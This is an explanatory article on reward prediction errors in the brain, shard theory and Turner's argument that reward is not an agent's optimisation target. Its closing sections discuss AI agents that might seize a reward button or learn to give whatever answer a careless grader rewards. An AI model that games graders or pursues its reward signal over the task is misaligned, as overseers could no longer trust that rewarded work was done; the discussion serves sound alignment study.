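# Human values as learned value functions rather than the brain's reward signal

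## Reward, prediction error and learned value in the brain

According to an account that has become popular among writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make artificial agents do what people intend), the brain learns human values. A newborn already has circuits that mark some outcomes as good, such as sugar when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain. Over a lifetime, signals from these circuits train other parts of the brain to evaluate people, places, projects and principles. On this account, a person's values are these learned evaluations, and the innate signal that trained them is not itself what the person values. Proponents of shard theory, which describes a value as a set of influences on decisions that particular contexts trigger, have argued for this most forcefully. Their opponents hold that the innate signal continues to determine what people want throughout life.

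Both sides use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a machine learns to behave from signals of how well things are going. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) trace the field's ideas from the conditioning experiments of Pavlov and Thorndike around 1900, through the learning algorithms that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto devised in the 1980s, to the neuroscience of the 1990s. Because these ideas moved between fields, several terms now have more than one meaning, and "reward" is the most ambiguous.

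### Reward, pleasure and dopamine

Primary reward is the signal that innate brain circuits produce in response to outcomes such as eating sugar when hungry or getting relief from pain. This signal is distinct from the sugar itself, since the same spoonful may produce a strong signal before a meal and a weak one after it. For most purposes, one can treat punishment as negative reward. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* does this, though it acknowledges that this is an oversimplification.

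Some scientists use the word "reward" differently. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses it for the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object, an act or an internal state, as shown when the animal approaches the thing, consumes it and repeats what led to it. In this sense, a light that has come to predict food is itself rewarding. *Putting desire on a budget*, an article on dopamine and energy expenditure, calls the term ambiguous and uses it to mean positive information about outcomes. The claim that people seek reward is therefore close to a truism if reward means whatever they value, but a bold hypothesis if it means the innate signal.

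The theory of learning does not refer to pleasure. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, writes that rewards induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. He notes that emotions are difficult to investigate in animals, whereas experimenters can trace learning to signals in particular neurons. A drink may both give pleasure and train behaviour, but the equations below have no term for how it feels, so evidence that a drink trains the brain does not by itself show that the person or animal enjoys it.

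Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release onto large parts of the brain, including the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep forebrain structure that helps select actions. By the 1990s, researchers had good reasons to connect it with reward. Amphetamine and cocaine prolong its influence on the receiving neurons. Rats will press a bar to electrically stimulate the pathways that dopamine neurons use, and they often prefer this to food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. These findings fit both the idea that dopamine is the brain's reward signal and the idea that it marks the gap between reward and expectation. Researchers had to record from single neurons to distinguish the two.

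### The temporal-difference rule

Evidence that expectation matters for learning first came from behaviour. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. Experimenters then present the light together with a sound, and food still follows. When they later test the sound alone, the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. The sound and the food had occurred together many times, so pairing alone cannot explain learning. The light already fully predicted the food, so the sound added no information.

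In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as a formula in which the strength of each cue changes in proportion to the difference between the reward that arrives and the total that all the cues present predict. If the light predicts 1, the sound predicts 0 and food worth 1 arrives, the difference is zero and neither cue's strength changes. The formula also covers cases where a light and a sound are trained separately until each predicts 1, then presented together with a single reward worth 1. The animal expects 2 and gets 1, so its response to each cue weakens even though it received food on every trial.

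Rescorla and Wagner's formula treats a whole trial as one event, with no time inside it. Sutton and Barto's algorithms added time by way of a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much future reward follows from a situation or action. Written out, the value at time t is the expected sum

V(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is primary reward and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, juice worth 1 that is two steps away has a value of 0.81 now.

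Taken literally, this would oblige an animal to wait for all of its future rewards before it could check an estimate. The way round lies in the sum itself. Everything after the first term is simply the discounted value of the next moment, so a correct estimate must satisfy V(now) = r + γV(next), on average. An animal can test that from one moment to the next, and any mismatch is a usable error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

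This δ is the reward prediction error. It equals the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected a moment before. The temporal-difference rule then adds αδ to V(now), so a negative error lowers the estimate. The learning rate α sets how much a given error changes it.

Suppose a cue, such as a tone, sounds at unpredictable times and is followed by a drop of juice worth 1, with α = 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. On the first trial the cue has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(cue) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the animal expects 0.5, so the juice produces an error of only 0.5, and V(cue) rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25, and V(cue) rises to 0.875.

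| Trial | V(cue) at the start | Error at the cue | Error when juice is due | V(cue) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Meanwhile, the cue begins to produce its own error. Nothing predicts the cue, so the value just before it stays near 0, and the error when it arrives is 0 + V(cue) − 0. On each rewarded trial, the errors at the cue and the juice add up to 1. As V(cue) rises, the error therefore moves from the juice to the cue, the first event that predicts the juice. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

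After three trials, V(cue) equals half of the latest reward, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the first. A learned value like this is a weighted sum of past rewards in which recent trials count most, and it contains no information about what juice is or why it was good.

Because the formula includes V(next) as well as r, one cue can also gain value from another. If a flash now precedes the tone and no juice follows, the tone still produces a positive error when it sounds, and the flash gains value although it has never led to juice. Animals do learn this way, and psychologists call it second-order conditioning. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that with many such pairings the effect reverses, and the flash becomes a sign that reward is not coming.

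### The monkey recordings

In 1997, Schultz and colleagues compared the temporal-difference equations with a decade of recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired the burst after the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. No sight or sound marked that moment, so the dip implies that the brain tracked when the juice was due.

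Most of the neurons (55 to 80 per cent) matched the worked example, with a burst at unexpected juice, a burst at the cue that predicted it, and a dip when expected juice was omitted. The burst was the same for a morsel of apple as for juice, so it did not distinguish one kind of reward from another. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not produce it, which is evidence against a general response to anything important, although novel stimuli did produce it for the first few presentations.

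Schultz and colleagues also simulated the equations, with cues at steps 10 and 20 of each trial and reward at step 60. Over training, the positive error moved from step 60 to step 10, and on a trial without reward the error became sharply negative at step 60. To get the timing right, they had to give each cue a separate adjustable weight for every moment after its onset, and they conceded that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might represent a stimulus in that way. The simplest version of the model predicts that when juice arrives half a second early or late, the burst returns and a dip occurs at the usual time. Existing recordings showed the burst in both cases, but the dip only when the juice was late.

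The missing burst matters to the dispute about values because a trained monkey still receives and drinks its juice. A neuron that signalled primary reward should fire every time this happens. So, presumably, should one that signalled pleasure, unless juice stops being enjoyable once it is predictable. Most of the recorded neurons did not respond to the predicted juice. Dopamine may do other things, but these bursts are a fair candidate for the signal that adjusts expectations and a poor one for what people mean by "chasing a reward".

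### How the critic trains the actor

An animal must choose actions as well as predict rewards, and it can be hard to tell which choice led to an outcome. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, which may not reach a dead end until many steps after a wrong turn. It must then learn which of its turns was the mistake. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens or a disappointment weakens. A learner that assigns credit wrongly will acquire useless habits.

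One solution divides the learner into a critic and an actor. The critic holds the value function and supplies the prediction error, δ. The actor selects actions according to a rule called its policy. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, describe these as separate memory structures, with the error as the critic's evaluation of the actor's actions. The same δ updates both parts, changing the critic's value function to bring δ towards zero and shifting the actor's policy towards actions that positive errors have followed.

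In an extended version of the juice example, the animal is in a corridor with two doors. Going through the left door triggers the tone and then the juice, while nothing happens behind the right one. V(cue) has already reached 0.875, but the value of the corridor is still 0. By chance, the animal goes left. The tone sounds, and the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, before any juice arrives. That error strengthens the tendency to go left. When the juice arrives, the error is only 0.125.

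If the juice dispenser had failed that day, the tone's learned value would still have strengthened the choice of the left door, even though the trial delivered no primary reward. The missing juice would have produced a negative prediction error a moment later, lowering V(cue). If the juice remained absent for long enough, the habit should fade, which psychologists call extinction. In the pure form of the scheme, the actor receives only the prediction error, never r itself, and once learning is well under way, most of that error consists of changes in learned value.

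The claim that learned evaluations direct behaviour rests on this mechanism. The equations are equally consistent with the rival view, that human values are the brain's reward signal, because the critic estimates future primary reward, and primary reward keeps correcting the estimate.

The prediction error, δ, can also steer an animal directly, without first changing a habit. Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature in an arena with blue, green and red blocks, of which the blue held the most reward and the red the least. After training, its learned values were just three numbers, one for each colour. Although no reward arrived while it looked around, δ went positive when it turned its gaze towards a place with more blue in view and negative when it turned back. A simple rule, to continue while δ is positive and otherwise pick a new direction at random, is enough to take such a creature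 towards the blue block. The same rule accounts for how bees forage among flowers that yield variable amounts.

The prediction error δ is broadcast as a single number, which carries the size of a surprise but not its cause. Schultz and colleagues warn that an agent unable to tell which stimulus was responsible might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, and they suppose that other structures must work out the details. The formulas above partly address this by updating only the cues that were present, but much ambiguity remains. For example, a girl whose grandmother praises her drawings might come to value drawing or pleasing her grandmother, and the size of δ does not determine which.

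### Cached value and model-based evaluation

V(cue) is a cached value, a stored estimate of the cue's worth that the animal can use without working out the cue's consequences each time. In model-based evaluation, the animal predicts an option's outcomes and judges the option by how much it values them at that moment.

For years a woman has turned left out of her office to buy lunch at a good bakery. At noon a colleague tells her that the bakery has closed. Under the temporal-difference rule, the cached value of turning left stays what it was that morning, because only disappointing trips can lower it. If that value was 1 and α is 0.5, it would take three such trips to bring it down to 0.125. Model-based evaluation instead predicts that turning left will lead to a closed bakery and no lunch, so the value of the option falls to zero before she has taken a step. A brain could use both methods,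 so she may still set off to the left out of habit and remember at the corner.

*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* says that cached values take much less computation than model-based methods, because the learner refines one number step by step, but that they need extensive experience and do worse when the environment changes rapidly. A cached value is built from past rewards, while model-based evaluation needs a present standard for judging the outcome it predicts. That standard might be another learned value or the innate circuits' response to the outcome as the person now imagines it. Much of the disagreement about human values is over which of these it is.

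### Where the parts sit in the brain

Researchers usually assign primary reward to the hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old regions that regulate hunger, temperature, breathing and other basic functions. They assign the prediction error to dopamine neurons in two midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They assign learned value to the striatum, the amygdala (a cluster of nuclei in the temporal lobe) and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Many systems assess sweetness, warmth, injury and so on, and the r in the equation stands for their net effect, so it probably doesn't correspond to any single signal in the brain.

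Some of the map is supported by solid evidence. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that some neurons in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, respond both to a cue for sugar and to the sugar itself, and that damage to the core of this region impairs both the learning and the performance of conditioned responses. The learning plausibly takes place where fibres from the cortex, carrying information about the situation, meet striatal neurons. Those connections change when activity in the cortical fibre and the striatal neuron coincides with dopamine, which is roughly what a rule built on δ requires.

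Other parts are in dispute. Lloyd and Dayan present the common proposal that the critic is in the ventral (lower) striatum and the actor in the dorsal (upper) striatum. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* instead maps them onto two kinds of striatal tissue, the patches and the matrix around them, with the critic's values in the connections from cortex to the patches. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* leaves open whether the brain uses an actor and critic or some other reinforcement-learning algorithm. According to Schultz, certain neurons outside the midbrain, in the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex, also signal the prediction error.

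The critic is whatever holds the value estimates, so the argument about human values barely changes if the critic turns out to be in a different part of the brain. Doubts about dopamine matter more, because it supplies most of the direct evidence that brains compute the prediction error, δ. Researchers still disagree about what dopamine signals. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value, while *The phantastic organ* takes dopamine to encode confidence in a plan of action.

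## How shard theory says a value forms

In September 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, an essay on how a brain that learns from reward could come to care about apple juice, children and friends. Both work on AI alignment. Pope is a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

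CHAI's short summary, also titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), illustrates how a person learns to care with the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers an innate reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and the person becomes more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations.

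### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions:

1. The cortex starts out locally random. Genes lay out its regions and the main connections between them, but leave the fine wiring within each region mostly to chance and learning.
2. The brain learns by predicting. It continually guesses what it will sense and think next, compares the guess with what happens, and adjusts. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning. Over time it produces a world model, a set of representations of objects, people and places and of how they behave.
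3. The brain learns by reinforcement. Innate circuits respond to simple outcomes, such as sugar on a hungry baby's tongue, and their reward signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

The random start matters because the genome can't contain a circuit that finds and rewards the concept of a friend if every brain builds that concept from its own experience. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that genes do specify some circuits, including those that keep the heart beating and probably those behind the flinch from pain and infants' tendency to follow faces with their eyes. He also said people aren't born as blank slates, because genes can make one person's reward circuits respond more strongly to sugar than another's.

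When the host, Daniel Filan, asked why anyone should believe the assumptions, Pope referred him to a long series of essays by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, and to the similarities between brains and artificial neural networks. In several studies, for instance, the internal activity of language models predicted activity in the language areas of people's brains as they processed the same text. That is some evidence that brains learn by predicting, but it has little bearing on the more contentious assumption that reward builds values.

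The assumption about reinforcement also leaves open how credit assignment works. In the overview *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) suggests, only as a plausible example, a very crude rule that strengthens whatever the brain was computing in the last thirty seconds, except what it was already computing just before. This would strengthen some random twitches too, but twitches don't reliably precede reward, so their gains would not add up. Udell also concedes that shard theory has no good account of why people get better at assigning credit as they age. A man of fifty may realise, without any fresh punishment, that a decision he made at thirty was a mistake, but an innate circuit that detects sugar and pain cannot detect that insight.

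### The apple-juice story

Pope and Turner build the essay around a story about a baby, which they present as speculation. In the story, she has an innate circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. One day she grabs a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity sent her arm towards the pouch. After enough repetitions, she reflexively reaches for any pouch that appears in the middle of her visual field. She still has no concept of juice that she can't see, so a pouch behind her doesn't affect what she does.

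Meanwhile, she has been building her world model through prediction, and at some point the model begins to represent the pouch as still there when she looks away. She then happens to turn round, and the sight of the pouch sets off the reflex, so she grabs it and drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and links the turn to the representation active at the time, which was of juice behind her. The sight of the pouch already has a cached value, like the tone behind the left-hand door, so the turn gains strength before she tastes any sugar.

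The next step is crude planning. To predict what she will see, the baby has had to learn what her own movements do. With little more than this knowledge, a circuit can trigger a movement whenever the world model predicts that the movement will bring a pouch into view, and reward strengthens that circuit. The events leading to reward can also involve other people. In Udell's version, a baby's crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab, and credit assignment strengthens both the crying and the grabbing.

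By this time other rewards have built other circuits. A baby who kept turning between juice on one side of the room and a friendly adult on the other would reach neither, so reward favours a planner that settles on one. Pope and Turner describe this settling as bidding, meaning that the juice circuits, when active, raise the probability of plans that, according to the world model, end in drinking juice. The essay does not specify how the planner adds up these influences, which is a large gap because most of what people would call choosing happens at that step.

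A shard is the whole set of context-triggered influences that similar past rewards have built. The juice shard includes the reaching reflex, the turn towards hidden juice and the planning rules that came later.

Sugar is an easy case because a simple detector on the tongue can trigger the reward. Pope and Turner say they don't know how the innate reward system handles harder cases. For example, a man who sends a drunken text and later feels embarrassed seems to receive a punishment, but genes can't encode a detector for embarrassing texts.

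### Why the shard aims at juice

Pope and Turner argue that reward can strengthen only brain activity that took place, so the baby does not learn to value whatever turns her sugar circuit on. Her representation of a pouch behind her helped to produce the turn, so reward could strengthen it. She had no concept of a reward circuit, so no thought about activating one contributed to the decision or could be strengthened by credit assignment. She learns about juice many years before she learns about reward circuits, if she ever does.

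By then the juice shard exists and affects how she judges new ideas. Suppose a surgeon offers her a wire that would stimulate her sugar circuit directly, a practice known as wireheading. Using her world model, she correctly predicts that the wire would produce a great deal of reward and that she would drink less juice. The juice shard therefore counts against the plan, as do her shards for friends and work. Reward has shaped her values without becoming her goal, and Udell explains why people avoid heroin in the same way. They know that the drug would produce a huge reward, but they foresee that this reward would build a drug-seeking shard at the expense of everything they now care about.

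The explanation is coherent, but people's reluctance to stimulate their own reward circuits is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A learner that aimed at reward and relied on cached values might also decline, because it would have no stored value for an operation it had never undergone. After a few sessions with the wire, both accounts predict that the person would return, as the bar-pressing rats did. The accounts make different predictions about someone who understands exactly what the wire would do and has no other reason to refuse it, such as fear of surgery. She should accept if she evaluates plans by the reward they will bring, but refuse if she evaluates them by the juice, the friends and the work.

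The argument also depends on what people think about when they choose. Adults often think "this will feel good". Pleasure is the nearest thing to the reward signal that most people consider, and if reward follows the thought, the mechanism in the juice story strengthens that thought. Shard theory therefore allows for people who chase pleasure, but it also gives a reason to expect many values to be about other things, because thoughts about other things come first and guide most of early life.

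### A value as an influence on decisions

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. The context is everything that reaches a circuit from elsewhere in the brain, so it includes memories and trains of thought as well as sights and smells. In standard economic models, by contrast, each person has a single ranking of outcomes that applies in every context.

On the AXRP podcast, Pope discussed people who keep Oreo biscuits out of reach because they know they would eat them. He pointed out that this would be pointless for someone with fixed weights for biscuits and fitness, who could simply decide whether to eat one. It makes sense if seeing a biscuit triggers one shard and thinking about health in the abstract triggers another. While a person is thinking about her health, she can put the biscuits where she won't see them. The essay explains in the same way why shoppers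 avoid the sweets aisle.

Even with this definition, values are not easy to infer from behaviour. The essay gives the example of an urge to eat a donut, which could have several causes. Past sugar rewards may have built the urge, or years of sharing donuts with colleagues may have, in which case it has more to do with company than with sugar. To find out, one would have to change the context, for instance by offering the same person the donut when she is alone or has just had lunch.

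The definition is also very broad. A habit of taking the left-hand staircase fits it, because the habit influences decisions in a particular context, but few people would call that a value. Filan raised this problem, observing that plans often come to mind just because they are easy or familiar. Pope answered that people call an influence a value when they and those around them endorse it. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed this, but she wants to remain a good person. The reply is sensible, but it adds a condition missing from the essay's definition and makes a value depend partly on what a person thinks of her own motives.

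### Altruism, biases and sunflowers

Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a pond in front of them, but far fewer give the price of those shoes to save a child in another country. The philosopher Peter Singer devised this comparison to argue that distance makes no moral difference. Pope and Turner use it to ask why people respond differently to the two cases.

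Shard theory's explanation of concern for children assumes that an innate circuit crudely detects smiles and produces reward. An adult who comforts a lost child or makes a child laugh gets this reward, and credit assignment strengthens concern for the child's happiness and safety. Nearly all of these events happen face to face, so the resulting shard responds most strongly to a child the person can see. By the same reasoning, a charity appeal about ten thousand children does not trigger ten thousand times the concern, because nobody has a history of comforting ten thousand children at once.

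Shard theory explains some familiar biases in a similar way. People who have just eaten tend to choose fruit for a future meal, while hungry people tend to choose a chocolate bar. Pope and Turner think this is because hunger changes which shards are active at the moment of choosing. The usual interpretation is that people mispredict their later tastes, but Pope and Turner think many people predict them perfectly well. They suggest that people commit the sunk-cost fallacy, persisting with something because of what they have already put into it, partly because the shards that favour the current activity are already active. The activity's benefits are also concrete, while those of the alternative are only imagined.

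A theory that could explain any behaviour would be worthless. To show that shard theory rules some behaviours out, Pope and Turner invent an effect in which tall sunflowers make people timid and easier to sell things to. They look for past rewards that could have built such a response, find none, and conclude that no such shard exists.

But they knew that when they invented it, and Pope called the case "a retrodiction instead of a prediction" on AXRP. The effect would have been easy to explain if it had been real. Children spend years looking up at adults who tell them what to do, and a tall plant with a round head might trigger some of the same compliance. Reward histories are so long, and researchers know so little about any particular one, that a determined theorist can nearly always find an explanation in them. The account of the drowning child has the same weakness. An evolved preference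 for helping neighbours would produce the same pattern, as would a rescuer's ability to see that the rescue has worked.

The explanations suggest some predictions that could fail. If face-to-face reward is why visible children move people more than distant ones, the difference should be smaller in people who have spent years helping distant children and hearing back from them. A person also should not acquire a taste for something that has never led to reward, even indirectly. But Pope concedes that most of the theory's successes concern facts about people that were already known. Udell wrote that shard theory would probably not work out, and that the cases it had not explained might refute it.

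In *Shard Theory*, a review of shard theory as an account of humans, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's central emphasis on context resembles what psychologists already knew from conditioning. ErisApprentice also faults the theory for leaving out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory suggests.

### The pigeons that cut their losses

Pope and Turner report one experiment that seems to contradict their theory. In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012) trained eight pigeons to peck a green key for food. In the crucial trials, a bird pecked green 10, 15 or 20 times before the light went off. After pecking a white key once, the bird could return to green or switch to a red key, which always delivered food after 10 pecks.

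For four of the birds, the green key delivered food after 30 pecks in total, so a bird that had already made 10 had 20 to go. These birds went back to green on 76.5 per cent of trials after 10 pecks (not a statistically significant preference with only four birds), 87.8 per cent after 15 and 95.8 per cent after 20. Going back never saved them any pecks, since green required more than the other key after 10 or 15 pecks and the same number after 20.

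For the other four birds, the number of pecks still to make on green was drawn at random from 10, 15, 20 and 30, regardless of how many the bird had already made. All four strongly preferred the red key, however many pecks they had already made.

Pope and Turner explain sunk costs by proposing that people and pigeons persist because the circuits behind the current activity are already active. By that explanation, both groups should have persisted, since both had just been pecking green. The remaining work doesn't explain the difference either, because the random group needed 18.75 more pecks on green on average, slightly fewer than the 20 that the other birds usually accepted after making 10. The groups differed in whether earlier pecks had ever brought food closer. Pope and Turner acknowledge that this result conflicts with their explanation, though they allow that they may have applied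 their own theory wrongly.

In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, which they call a preliminary study, Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) directly tested the role of past reward. Their pigeons chose between a key that took two pecks and one that at first took between 4 and 13, depending on the bird. The birds committed the sunk cost fallacy only in conditions that included separate trials on which pecking the second key's colour had led to food.

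Together, the two studies count against the idea that being in the middle of an activity is enough to produce the fallacy. They fit shard theory's broader claim that past rewards build tendencies that particular contexts trigger, but they fit competing theories just as well. For the birds that persisted, 15 pecks on green had regularly preceded food, so a critic would have learned a high cached value for that situation.

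### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the case for shard theory as an account of human values runs as follows:

1. Genes leave the fine wiring of the cortex largely random, so they cannot install complex values there directly.
2. By learning to predict, the brain builds a world model with concepts such as juice, friend and child.
3. Innate circuits produce reward for simple outcomes, and this reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that credit assignment picks out as having led to it.
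4. The thoughts that lead to reward are mostly about things in the world, and seldom about reward itself.
5. Reward therefore builds circuits that steer decisions towards those things, most strongly in situations like the ones in which reward came.
6. Once they exist, these circuits influence decisions directly, including decisions about whether to alter one's own rewards or values.
7. A value is a contextual influence on decisions.
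8. Human values are therefore learned circuits that reward built, and in general they do not aim at reward.

The essay claims that rewarded thoughts are seldom about reward, which is an empirical claim, but it offers only the juice story as support and no data. It also claims that the circuits influence decisions directly, but doesn't say how long they last when the rewards stop. If they soon fade without fresh primary reward, defenders of the rival view can fairly reply that the innate signal still determines what people want. The essay's account of what a value is, however, is a definition, so someone who thinks a person's values are the ends she would endorse after careful reflection could accept every claim about the brain and still reject the conclusion.

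### Three claims under one name

"Values are learned" can mean at least three things. One example is a woman who has sung in the same choir for twenty years. On the critic version, her value is her brain's high estimate of future reward from choir evenings. On the circuit version, it is the set of reinforced circuits that bring the choir to mind and make her more likely to go. On the ends version, it is an outcome she has learned to treat as worth having for its own sake, such as the choir doing well.

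If she lost her voice, the three versions would lead to different predictions. The critic's cached estimate would stay high until a run of disappointing evenings brought it down. The reinforced circuits would keep producing the old urge on rehearsal nights or when she passed the hall. If the choir's success were one of her ends, she might start raising money for it that week, even though fundraising had never brought her any reward. One brain could contain all three, since a critic can train circuits and some of those circuits may represent ends. But evidence for one version doesn't necessarily support another. The recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, for example, bear most directly on the critic.

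Shard theory identifies values with learned circuits. Pope accepts that the brain also learns to score situations and thoughts, but on AXRP he denied that people value these scores. He argued that nobody wants brain surgery that would leave them convinced that everything in the world was going well. In shard theory, the scores help shape behaviour, and values are the resulting influences on what a person does.

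The juice story still shifts towards the ends version. The baby's first reflex is only a circuit, but a shard that favours any plan, even a new one, that the world model expects to lead to juice comes close to having juice as an end. Pope and Turner need such a shard to explain why she would refuse the surgeon's wire, because a reflex to grab a visible pouch has no bearing on a decision about surgery. Experiments showing that reward trains reflexes and habits therefore support the start of their story much better than its conclusion.

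## The argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The juice story applies a general claim that Turner had defended earlier in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes an agent's thinking, as a chisel shapes a statue, without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. Textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, and many people infer that a clever enough learner will end up wanting the signal and treating everything else as a means to it. Turner argues that this does not follow.

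Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that it would be fun to see her friends, that the pizza shop is close by and that she should get out her wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward. If she had been thinking that pizza would set off her reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough such evenings she would increasingly act for the sake of reward. Turner believes that some people do care about reward for itself, and he grants in a footnote that most people would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the reverse.

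Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can satisfy it without any internal representation of reward. We learn little about whether an agent meets the definition by watching it succeed, because as long as eating pizza and getting reward go together, an agent that pursues pizza behaves just like one that pursues reward.

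### What the essay claims

The title covers three claims, which Turner later listed separately. One is that the definition of reward doesn't make it an agent's goal. Engineers design learning algorithms to produce agents that collect a lot of reward, but what the resulting agent pursues depends on how it makes decisions. Several alignment researchers replied that they had drawn this distinction years before. Other readers insisted that an agent must optimise reward to count as a reinforcement-learning agent. That definition wouldn't settle whether people optimise reward, since researchers would still have to find out whether people are reinforcement-learning agents in that sense.

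Turner also claims that a reward function does not measure how good outcomes are. Trainers who want a robot to put trash in a bin may reward it for moving closer to the bin because this speeds up learning, even though they see no value in a robot standing beside a bin for its own sake. They choose such rewards to change the robot, and the size of the reward at any moment reflects what the robot still has to learn. Similarly, the fact that sugar triggers reward in a hungry baby helps explain how she will change, but it does not establish how much sugar matters to her or anyone else.

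The remaining claim is that trained agents will not mainly seek their reward signal, though Turner expected them to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in it. Experiments could refute this prediction, and most of the argument over the essay has been about it.

### What a single reward changes

Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly after it gets reward. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, uses the rule

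Δθ = αR∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine this probability. R is the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely.

Suppose a robot can either collect trash or press a button that delivers reward directly. Each action has a score that starts at 0, and the robot picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the robot picks an action that had probability p, the rule raises that action's score by αR(1 − p) and lowers the other score by the same amount.

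Let α and R both equal 1. The robot happens to collect trash and gets its reward. Since the probability of collecting trash was 0.5, the score for trash rises to 0.5 and the button's score falls to −0.5. The gap between them is now 1, so the probability of collecting trash rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A second rewarded choice of trash raises it to 0.82 and a third to 0.87.

Pressing the button might have brought ten times as much reward, but this made no difference because the rule has no term for what an untried action would have earned. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this in a simulation of a small policy. Traits that accompanied rewarded actions became more common, even though the reward did not depend on them. A trait that no available action displayed could not become more or less common, however well it would have correlated with reward.

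The outcome is very different if the robot presses the button even once. Suppose the probability of pressing starts at 1 per cent, so the score for trash is about 4.6 higher than the score for the button. If the robot presses the button and R is 10, the rule raises the button's score by 9.9 and lowers the score for trash by the same amount, which puts the button about 15.2 ahead. The robot will then choose trash only about once in four million times.

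The likelihood of that first press depends heavily on the agent's initial tendencies. If collecting trash keeps bringing a reward of 1, a robot whose chance of pressing starts at 1 per cent per choice has a little over a 40 per cent chance of pressing at least once in its first hundred choices, and nearly an 80 per cent chance in its first thousand. If it starts at one in a million, the chance over a thousand choices is only about 0.1 per cent. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this dependence with simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, under the heading of rich-get-richer dynamics.

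Turner accepts this. He advises keeping the button away from an artificial agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do to the agent, and says parents should keep cocaine out of the crib for much the same reason. He thinks an agent that already cares about trash will refuse to press the button once it understands that pressing would make it care about something else, just as the juice shard weighs against accepting the surgeon's wire. The argument therefore depends on a protected period in which other goals form before the agent can reach the button.

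The pizza example extends the argument from actions to thoughts, but the equation supports this step less well. According to the equation, reward makes an action more likely in a situation, but several trains of thought could produce the same action, and the equation does not determine which of them will be strengthened. The original essay said that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He still thinks it is easier for learning to build on ideas the agent already uses than to create new ones. That is plausible, but it is an additional assumption about how brains and networks change, and shard theory relies on it heavily.

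### Whether training selects for reward-seeking

Critics of the essay pointed out that training favours whatever gets the most reward. An agent that understands its situation and picks the actions it expects to bring reward should do at least as well as an agent that only tries to complete its tasks. If a careless grader rewards the wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions, an agent that always gives the right answer earns an average of 0.95 per question, while one that correctly predicts which answer the grader will reward earns 1. Over a long training run, that small advantage could determine which kind of agent training produces.

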